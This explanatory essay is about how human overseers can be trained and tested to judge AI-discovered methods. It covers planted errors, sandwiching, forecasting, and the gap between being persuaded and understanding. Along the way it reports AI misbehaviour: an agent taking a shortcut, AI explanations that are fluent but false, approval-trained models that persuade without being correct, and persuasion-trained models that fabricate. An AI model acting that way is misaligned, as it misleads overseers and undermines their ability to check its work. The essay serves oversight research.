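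An overseer can become very good at finding bugs but remain poor at judging whether a method will be safe on a future model, because only their bug-finding gets much correction.

For some decisions, a simple formula may be better than more training. Kahneman and Klein discuss an analysis of 136 studies that compared professionals' judgements with statistical formulas. The formulas did clearly better in 63 studies and clearly worse in eight. They do better largely because they apply weak cues consistently, while people given the same facts twice often reach different conclusions. But a formula needs many similar cases and a measurable outcome, and a new kind of discovery has neither. Someone must also notice when conditions change, and people tend to become passive when a formula makes the decisions.

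### Learning from old cases

If today's decisions come without feedback, overseers can practise on earlier ones. The mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 would make a good set. By Buzzard's count, for about 13% of the theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. A trainee could read a paper and its code, decide whether they match, and then see the answer. Someone who worked through the whole set would meet dozens of mismatches.

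This would teach people to compare what a check proved with what someone says it proved. The trainer would have to remove anything written after the answer came out, since a mistake is much easier to see once you know it is there.

Even with a well-prepared set of cases, trainees can learn to spot only the kinds of errors that somebody has already found. The worst errors in AI-discovered work may be ones that nobody has noticed, and trainees would learn to approve any case that contains one. Old cases also come from older systems, so someone who has learned to spot the mistakes of last year's model may feel more confident about judging this year's without being any better at it.

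### Planted errors

Airports use a technique called threat image projection to test screeners on rare threats. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener has to respond as if it were real, and then learns that it was a test. This gives screeners immediate feedback on threats that many of them will never see in a real bag.

Rarity itself makes targets easier to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in simulated luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

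Experienced specialists have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known diagnoses to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer was rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the readers were already experts.

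People probably miss rare targets because, when they seldom find anything, they begin to demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer rare targets afterwards. An overseer could similarly judge a dozen practice cases, half of them faulty, before starting a day's reviews.

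Planted errors train people to stay alert and to recognise known kinds of fault. A screener who misses a gun can see it once the software points it out, but a flaw in an unfamiliar proof may take hours to explain. A trainer can reverse an inequality or hide a shared source of mistakes, but can't plant a fault that no one has imagined. If the trainer plants errors carelessly, trainees may learn to notice a change of notation instead of the faulty reasoning.

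### How many cases would it take?

Suppose 2% of an AI's reports contain a serious error. This is close to the rate at which the monitor caught cheating in Chen and colleagues' experiment. An overseer who wants to meet 50 errors has to read an average of

50 ÷ 0.02 = 2,500 reports.

To be 95% sure of meeting 50 errors, the overseer would need to read about 3,100 reports. At one hour per report and 40 hours a week, even the average number needed would take more than a year. Reading the reports also gives the overseer no feedback unless somebody else finds the errors and points them out.

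A trainer can speed this up by planting the errors.

| Reports with a planted error | Reports needed for 50 planted errors | Time at 40 reports a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 25 weeks |
| 20% | 250 | about 6 weeks |
| 50% | 100 | 2.5 weeks |

If 20% of the reports contain planted errors, the overseer sees 50 errors in a tenth of the time and learns the answer to each. But the other 200 reports should contain about four real errors that nobody planted. If the answer key lists only planted errors, an overseer who finds these four will see them marked as false alarms, and may learn to ignore the errors the training was meant to help them catch. Someone should therefore check any objection to a report with no planted error before marking it wrong.

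The change in frequency also affects how often the overseer's objections are right, even if the overseer's skill stays the same. Suppose the overseer finishes training able to catch 90% of errors, but also objects to 10% of sound reports. In 1,000 training reports, 20% of which contain errors, the overseer makes 180 correct objections and 80 mistaken ones, so 69% are right. In 1,000 real reports, 2% of which contain errors, the overseer makes 18 correct objections and 98 mistaken ones, so only 16% are right. Colleagues may lose patience, and the overseer may start to object less often. Training should include some long runs at the realistic error rate so that the overseer expects a high share of mistaken objections.

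### Problems that someone else can grade

Old cases and planted errors mostly test whether people can find faults they can understand. Overseers of very capable systems also have to judge work that is beyond them. They could practise this in a field where other people are experts but they are not. For example, a machine-learning researcher could review an AI's answers to hard organic chemistry questions, with the AI's help, and a chemist could then grade the researcher's decisions. Ajeya Cotra proposed this kind of research in 2021. It later became known as sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between the supervisors' and the specialists'.

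Suitable problems already exist in GPQA, a set of difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists in the relevant subject answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they spent more than half an hour on each question and could search the web. These outsiders resemble an overseer who has good general training but lacks the specialist knowledge needed to settle a question.

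Such exercises could teach people which claims to check first, how to question a system that knows more than they do, and when to refuse to decide. They are probably the closest substitute for judging superhuman work. But the grades depend on specialists, who were wrong or disagreed with the answer key on about a third of the GPQA questions. A trainee who gets stuck on the chemistry can also look it up, while for an AI's new concept there may be nothing to look up and no specialist who can say whether the trainee was right to reject it.

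### Forecasts that come due

Forecasts don't need a specialist to grade them, because events supply the answer. Before an experiment, an overseer could state the probability that a method will work on a larger model. A common way to mark the forecast is the Brier score,

score = (probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An overseer who gives the method an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it works and 0.64 if it fails. Always saying 50% earns 0.25 every time. Over many forecasts, the scores show whether the overseer knows more than a coin toss and whether events given an 80% chance really happen about 80% of the time.

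Training can modestly improve such forecasts. In a large tournament on world politics, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of instruction in probabilistic reasoning improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained people.

Forecasting trains people to match their confidence to the evidence, and unlike exercises with planted errors, it can use questions nobody can answer yet. Overseers can score predictions about next week's experiment, but not about how a system will behave in five years or in a situation too dangerous to test. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements may carry that confidence over to long-term ones. An excellent record on weekly forecasts could therefore make an overseer too confident in the most important long-term judgements.

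### Training against a machine

AI systems can supply practice as well as material to judge. Chess players have had machine opponents since the 1970s, long before the machines could beat the best humans. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used tournament records from 1970 to 2000 to test whether playing against computers helped. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but reached players in the Soviet Union and its successor states only after 1989, which created two natural experiments. Western players improved after 1977, and the others partly caught up after 1989.

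Better coaching or a general interest in chess could also have caused these changes, but players improved more with White than with Black, which points to chess computers as the cause. A technical limitation made early chess computers better opponents for someone playing White. Players who had few tournaments nearby also gained more, presumably because they had fewer people to practise with. The working paper covers more than 50,000 players, while the version that Gaessler and Piezunka published covers over 20,000.

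Only chess players weaker than the available machines benefited from training with them, and the later gains among Go players also came from programs far stronger than they were. This is encouraging for overseers, who will have plenty of stronger systems to practise with. But the chess players who trained with computers became worse at exploiting opponents' blunders, because the machines rarely made the careless mistakes that tired people make.

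An overseer's job is to notice an AI system's mistakes. If practice material contains only human mistakes, trainees may become good at finding those and miss the ones AI systems make. If it all comes from one AI system, they may learn that system's habits and be unprepared for the next. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI can improve human performance* recommends combining AI training with human partners and real practice. Overseers could follow this advice by practising on a mix of errors that people planted, errors from several AI systems, and real errors from past work.

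The chess players' gains are good evidence that people can learn from a stronger opponent, but they provide little evidence about whether people can learn to judge a stronger system when no one tells them the result.

### Keeping a skill that is seldom needed

An overseer may learn in January how a training method fails and not need that knowledge until October. Two findings from memory research could help. The first is that people remember material longer if they try to recall it than if they reread it. In 2006, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they remembered. The students who reread recalled more after five minutes (81% compared with 75%) but less after a week (42% compared with 56%).

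Christopher Rowland's 2014 meta-analysis found that recall beat rereading by half a standard deviation on average (g = 0.50). The effect was larger when people then saw the correct answer (g = 0.73) than when they didn't (g = 0.39). Overseers can at least get feedback on this kind of practice, because they are recalling something the team has already established and can check their answers against the notes from January.

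Second, several short sessions spread over time work better than one long session. John Donovan and David Radosevich (1999) put the average advantage at 0.46 standard deviations, though it was smaller for complex tasks. Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues (2008) tested different gaps by teaching obscure facts to more than 1,350 people. The best gap before a review depended on how long people had to remember the facts. It was one to three days for a test a week after the review (20% to 40% of the week), and roughly three to five weeks for a test a year after it (5% to 10% of the year).

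Spacing and recall practice work well together. In 2021 Alice Latimier and colleagues found that spreading out attempts at recall beat bunching them together by about three quarters of a standard deviation (g = 0.74). An overseer who learned about the agreement method in January could spend ten minutes in February predicting its accuracy on a new case without looking at the formula, then check the answer. Another case in May would show whether the knowledge had lasted.

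Most of this evidence comes from students learning words, facts and short texts. An overseer can memorise the rule that agreement is worthless when it comes from shared mistakes, but noticing shared mistakes in an unfamiliar report is a skill. The review cases should therefore look different each time, so that the overseer has to recognise the problem as well as recall the rule.

Skills like this can last for decades if people keep using them. Ericsson and Harwell describe pianists in their fifties and sixties who still practised for 10 to 15 hours a week. They only matched young experts on musical tasks, but had accumulated about 58,000 hours of practice, compared with the young pianists' 18,000. Practice over the previous ten years predicted their performance better than the lifetime total did. Results on a few recent cases may likewise predict an overseer's present skill better than a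 training record from several years ago.

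## How can one tell that an overseer has understood and not just been convinced?

An overseer who has read a clear explanation can describe the method, accept its conclusions and feel sure of both, whether or not the explanation is true. A test of understanding therefore has to require something the explanation didn't supply. Results on recent cases are evidence of an overseer's skill only if nobody could get those cases right by repeating what the AI system said.

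### Doing well in the lesson

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change that lets people remember something later and use it in new situations. Performance is what a teacher can observe during or right after a lesson.

A way of teaching that improves performance during practice can worsen performance later. In 2007 Rohrer and Taylor had people practise finding the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group did all the problems on one solid before starting the next, and the other group got the problems in mixed order. The mixed group solved fewer problems during practice but more on a test a week later. Mixed practice probably helped because people had to work out which method each problem needed, as they also had to on the test.

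Varied practice can help even when it leaves less time to practise the tested task. Kerr and Booth had some children throw beanbags at a target from three feet away, while others practised only from two and four feet. When everyone threw from three feet, the children who had practised from two and four feet were more accurate. In a task closer to an overseer's work, people learned to find faults in a simulated chemical plant. Those who practised on more varied problems made more mistakes at first but later solved more new problems.

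An overseer who correctly answers ten questions about one AI method just after reading about it has performed well, but questions about several methods, in mixed order and some weeks later, would test learning better. An overseer who struggled in the lesson should also get the later test, because people can learn a good deal without showing it at the time.

### The feeling of having learned

It would be much easier to ask overseers whether they understood. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested how far to trust such answers from 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. Each student took two classes on different topics. In one, students tried problems in small groups before the instructor showed the solution. In the other, they listened while an instructor solved the problems. For each topic, both kinds of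 class used the same problems, handouts and solutions.

After each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the course materials. After the active classes, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than after the lectures but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They seem to have taken the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. Students took the test immediately after class, so the study didn't measure how long the advantage lasted.

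Other studies differ on whether students feel they learn more from active teaching. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more from active sessions. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning.

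### Confident until asked to explain

But experts misjudge their own understanding too. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how something works until they try. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the 2002 procedure. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again.

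People rated their own understanding about half a standard deviation lower after trying to give an explanation (d = 0.49). They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People who recognise a device's function and main parts seem to mistake this for knowing how the parts produce the result.

In a later study by Matthew Fisher and Keil, university graduates judged fairly accurately how well they could explain everyday things such as WiFi, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree. A machine-learning researcher may therefore be least reliable when rating their own grasp of a new training method. Social expectations could make this worse, since overseers are supposed to understand the system. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that people overestimated their understanding more for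 topics they thought they ought to be able to explain, but they did not replicate this effect in a 2024 experiment with 255 students.

An overseer can rate their understanding of a method, write out how it works, and then rate their understanding again. This takes only a few minutes and can reveal gaps, but it won't catch a false explanation that has no gaps, because someone who has learned one can write it out fluently and feel just as confident afterwards.

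### What AI explanations do to judgement

Language models can write fluent explanations of almost anything. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of how AI systems had reached their decisions, with and without a language model's explanation of the chart. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust in the system by 0.26 points. The gains were largest for people who had seen the fewest such charts. The experiment did not measure whether anyone understood the systems better.

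Some people think they understand an AI system when they don't. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt that they understood a system after reading explanations of its behaviour, but predicted its decisions on new cases poorly.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. They recruited high-school graduates who knew the basics of science but couldn't be expected to solve the problems, which came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged an AI's answers to eight problems, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 saw different material with the answer. The study's figures imply these rates:

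| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| The AI's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

The useful measure is the gap between how often someone accepts correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones, because someone who accepts everything has a gap of zero. Arguments for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only five, so Palod and colleagues seem to go too far in calling one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. People shown arguments for and against the answer could tell right from wrong about as well as people shown the full reasoning, and they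 accepted fewer wrong answers. The groups were small enough that differences of a few points could be due to chance. Even the most cautious group accepted nearly half the wrong answers.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews related experiments. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct. In another experiment, people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. In a study by Moritz von Zahn and colleagues, explanations that made it easy to see how the model's reasoning differed from the person's own improved people's self-knowledge. Overseers could get some of this benefit by writing down a prediction before reading the AI's account, and by asking for the case against a result as well as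 the case for it.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

A lesson can also teach something false even when every answer in it is correct. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone. An AI gave the others the correct style for each building, with no explanation, a correct explanation, or an explanation that pointed to the wrong features. Everyone then classified six new buildings without help.

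| Help during the lesson | Correct during the lesson | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% |
| The AI's answer | 88% | 65% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 93% | 73% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86% | 63% |

People who had read wrong explanations did worse afterwards than people who had read correct ones, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.085). They still did better than people who had worked alone, probably because they had seen 12 correctly labelled buildings and could learn from the pictures. But their written descriptions of the styles were clearly worse than those of people who had seen only the AI's answers. The study therefore gives modest evidence that wrong explanations leave people knowing less than correct ones do, and no evidence that they are worse than having no AI.

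The first column matters more for oversight, because a supervisor watching these people work would have seen them get 86% right and had little reason to suspect they had learned the wrong features.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) recounts a case in which Isaac Newton gave a right answer for a wrong reason. In the 1690s, Samuel Pepys asked him which was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two sixes from 12, or at least three sixes from 18. Newton correctly chose the first, but his explanation would have led to wrong answers on slightly different problems.

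A new case can separate a good reason for an answer from a bad one. With fair dice, rolling at least one six with six dice (67%) is more likely than rolling at least two sixes with twelve (62%). If the dice are loaded to show a six a quarter of the time, the chances become 82% and 84%, so the second result is more likely. Anyone whose reason for choosing the first doesn't depend on how often a six comes up will still choose it, and will be wrong.

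### When training rewards approval

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people can rate an answer highly because it is convincing, even if it is wrong. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the model was trained on human feedback, it convinced people more often, but its answers were not correct more often, and people approved more of the wrong ones.

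*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that this kind of training raised the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. When the model advised on products, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. The increases were smaller on political questions, about 4% to 10%.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that models rewarded only for changing people's beliefs used objectionable tactics, including making things up, much more often. The reward favoured whatever changed beliefs most, whether or not it was honest. But models became both better behaved and more persuasive when the researchers told them which strategies to use and rewarded them for how they persuaded as well as how much.

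An AI tutor for overseers could therefore learn from how well they predict the results of real experiments after its lessons. It shouldn't learn from ratings of how clear or convincing the lessons were, because a false but pleasing explanation could earn high ratings but would seldom improve predictions.

### Illusions of understanding in science

In *Nature* in 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett raised this worry about whole research fields. They argued that scientists who rely on AI may fall for three illusions. They may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do, or that they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They may also think an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects its data and its makers. Science could then produce more results while people understand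 less.

One objection to Messeri and Crockett's argument is that science has always worked with partial understanding, so AI adds to an old problem. Shiffrin and colleagues give this objection some support, though their essay doesn't discuss Messeri and Crockett's argument in detail. They argue that nearly all scientists overestimate how well they understand even linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data, and that incomplete theories have still brought most of the benefits of modern science.

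Messeri and Crockett's examples suggest when partial understanding is safe. The equations for air flow are too complicated for engineers to rely on alone, so aircraft makers test their designs in wind tunnels. Similarly, a test can correct an overseer who misunderstands a training method, if someone can run the method on the model in question. Messeri and Crockett's warning matters more when no such test exists, or when everyone in a field uses the same AI system and nobody thinks of the test.

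Shiffrin and colleagues also list two illusions that are especially relevant to AI-discovered knowledge. People who know they don't understand something often assume the best experts do, and people who receive an explanation assume whoever gave it understands the subject. Both assumptions may be wrong for a method that an AI system found by itself.

### A model from mathematics

Mathematics teachers face a smaller version of this problem, because students can recite a proof without understanding it. In 2012, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and colleagues proposed seven kinds of question for testing whether someone has understood a proof, three about single lines and four about the whole proof.

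A good proof to try them on is the one Hodds and colleagues gave their students, which shows that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3, such as 3, 7 and 11. One version starts by assuming that a finite list contains them all. Multiplying all the numbers on the list together, then multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1, gives a new number of the form 4k + 3. Products of numbers of the form 4k + 1 also have that form, so the new number must have a prime factor of the form 4k + 3. No prime on the list divides the new number, so the list was incomplete.

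| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | Does 21 have the form 4k + 1? |
| Role of a statement | Why does the proof suppose that the list is complete? |
| Reason for a step | Why does no prime on the list divide the new number? |
| Main idea | What is the proof's strategy, in one sentence? |
| Structure | Which part shows that the new number has a factor of the right form? |
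| Use of the method elsewhere | Does the same argument work for primes of the form 4k + 1? |
| Illustration | What happens if the list is just 3 and 7? |

Someone who has memorised the proof could answer several of these. The question about primes of the form 4k + 1 is harder to answer from memory. The argument fails there because a number of that form need not have a prime factor of that form. For example, 21 = 3 × 7 has the form 4k + 1, but both its prime factors have the form 4k + 3. There are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, but proving this requires a different argument. A student who says that the same argument works has memorised the proof without understanding why it works.

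These questions would work for AI-written proofs with little change, since Lean or a short calculation can confirm many of the answers. Answers about training methods have to come from experiments.

### A test for one AI-found method

For example, Anthropic's agent took a shortcut by ignoring the weak teacher and training the strong model on the most common answer to each mathematics problem. An AI system might explain the method's success by saying that the strong model "refines the teacher's labels". This explanation is plausible but false, because the method never uses the labels.

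Two overseers read the explanation and the code. One works out that the teacher plays no part, and the other is persuaded by the explanation. Both can describe the procedure, and both rate their understanding at 6 out of 7.

The examiner first asks for a prediction. Say the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 80% with this method, and it would reach 85% with correct labels. The performance gap recovered is then (80 − 60) ÷ (85 − 60) = 0.80. What happens if a worse teacher is right only 50% of the time? The persuaded overseer expects the student and its score to get worse. The other overseer sees that the student will stay at 80%, so the score will rise:

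(80 − 50) ÷ (85 − 50) ≈ 0.86.

A method that scores better with a worse teacher can't be learning much from the teacher. The examiner can confirm the answer by running the experiment, without having to trust anyone.

The overseer then reads two short reports, one with a planted flaw. The sound report describes a high score on mathematics with a teacher whose labels were random. The flawed one describes a high score at choosing the better of two chat replies, where there are no repeated answers to count. An overseer who was persuaded without understanding is likely to reject the sound report and approve the flawed one. Including a sound report also identifies people who object to everything.

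The overseers then say when the method would fail. A good answer identifies problems where most attempts make the same mistake and includes a way to check. For example, an overseer might suggest collecting problems with a well-known trap. If the most common answer is wrong on 70 of 100 such problems, the method will teach the strong model 70 wrong answers. An answer like "It may struggle on harder problems" earns little credit because it is true of almost any method.

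Each overseer also teaches the method to a colleague, who then predicts the results of two new experiments. These predictions are a better measure than the colleague's opinion of the lesson, because an overseer who was only convinced could convince the colleague too. Some colleagues should predict the results of the same experiments from the code alone, because a good researcher may work out the answer without a lesson.

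A month later, both overseers get new cases, mixed with questions about other methods, and answer them without notes or an AI system. The pupils in Turkey who did worse once their chatbot was gone show why this last part is necessary. The scores might look like this:

| Task | Points available | Understood | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the procedure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Predict the result with a worse teacher | 4 | 4 | 0 |
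| Judge the sound and flawed reports | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Say when the method would fail | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Teach a colleague | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| New cases a month later | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 3 |

These scores are invented, and real overseers would fall in between. The total matters less than which tasks an overseer fails. Someone who scores 16 points but can't say when the method would fail doesn't understand it well enough to approve it for a new model.

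Researchers also need to check the test itself. They could deliberately give some volunteers a false explanation, as Spitzer and colleagues did, and tell them afterwards. If those volunteers pass, the questions are too easy. The building test had this weakness, because people could often recognise a style from the photographs regardless of which explanation they had read. To test understanding, a question must be one that people would get wrong if they relied on the false explanation.

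That makes such questions hard to write. The example works because its author knows both the true account of the method and a tempting false one. For a new discovery, examiners would have to think of rival explanations and look for cases where those explanations predict different results. They could start by asking several people and several AI systems why the method works, then focus on where the answers disagree.

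### When the AI supplies the right answers

In the example, an experiment shows whether the score rises or falls. Examiners who can't run the experiment may have to ask the AI system what would happen. If the system answers from its own false explanation, it will predict a fall. Examiners will then give full marks for the prediction to the overseer who was persuaded and none to the one who understood the method. Doing well on such a test shows only that the overseer has learned to predict what the AI will say.

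People can remember a false idea for years and teach it well, so testing overseers after a delay or having them teach colleagues won't show whether the idea is true. Planting flaws for overseers to find won't either, because examiners can plant only flaws they already recognise. A second AI system could write the answer key, but it might make the same mistake as the first.

Examiners can still test the overseer on claims that the examiners already know to be true or false. They could have the AI argue for 50 true claims and 50 false ones in the same field and style, and compare how many of each the overseer accepts. An overseer who accepts 45 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones is mostly responding to how persuasive the arguments are, so their agreement with the AI on an open question is weak evidence. Their agreement would deserve more trust if they had accepted only five of the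 false claims.

Even that overseer has shown skill only on claims that someone could check. If nobody can check a claim by experiment, proof or independent expert judgment, an examiner can establish that the overseer agrees with the AI and can give reasons, but not that the reasons are true.
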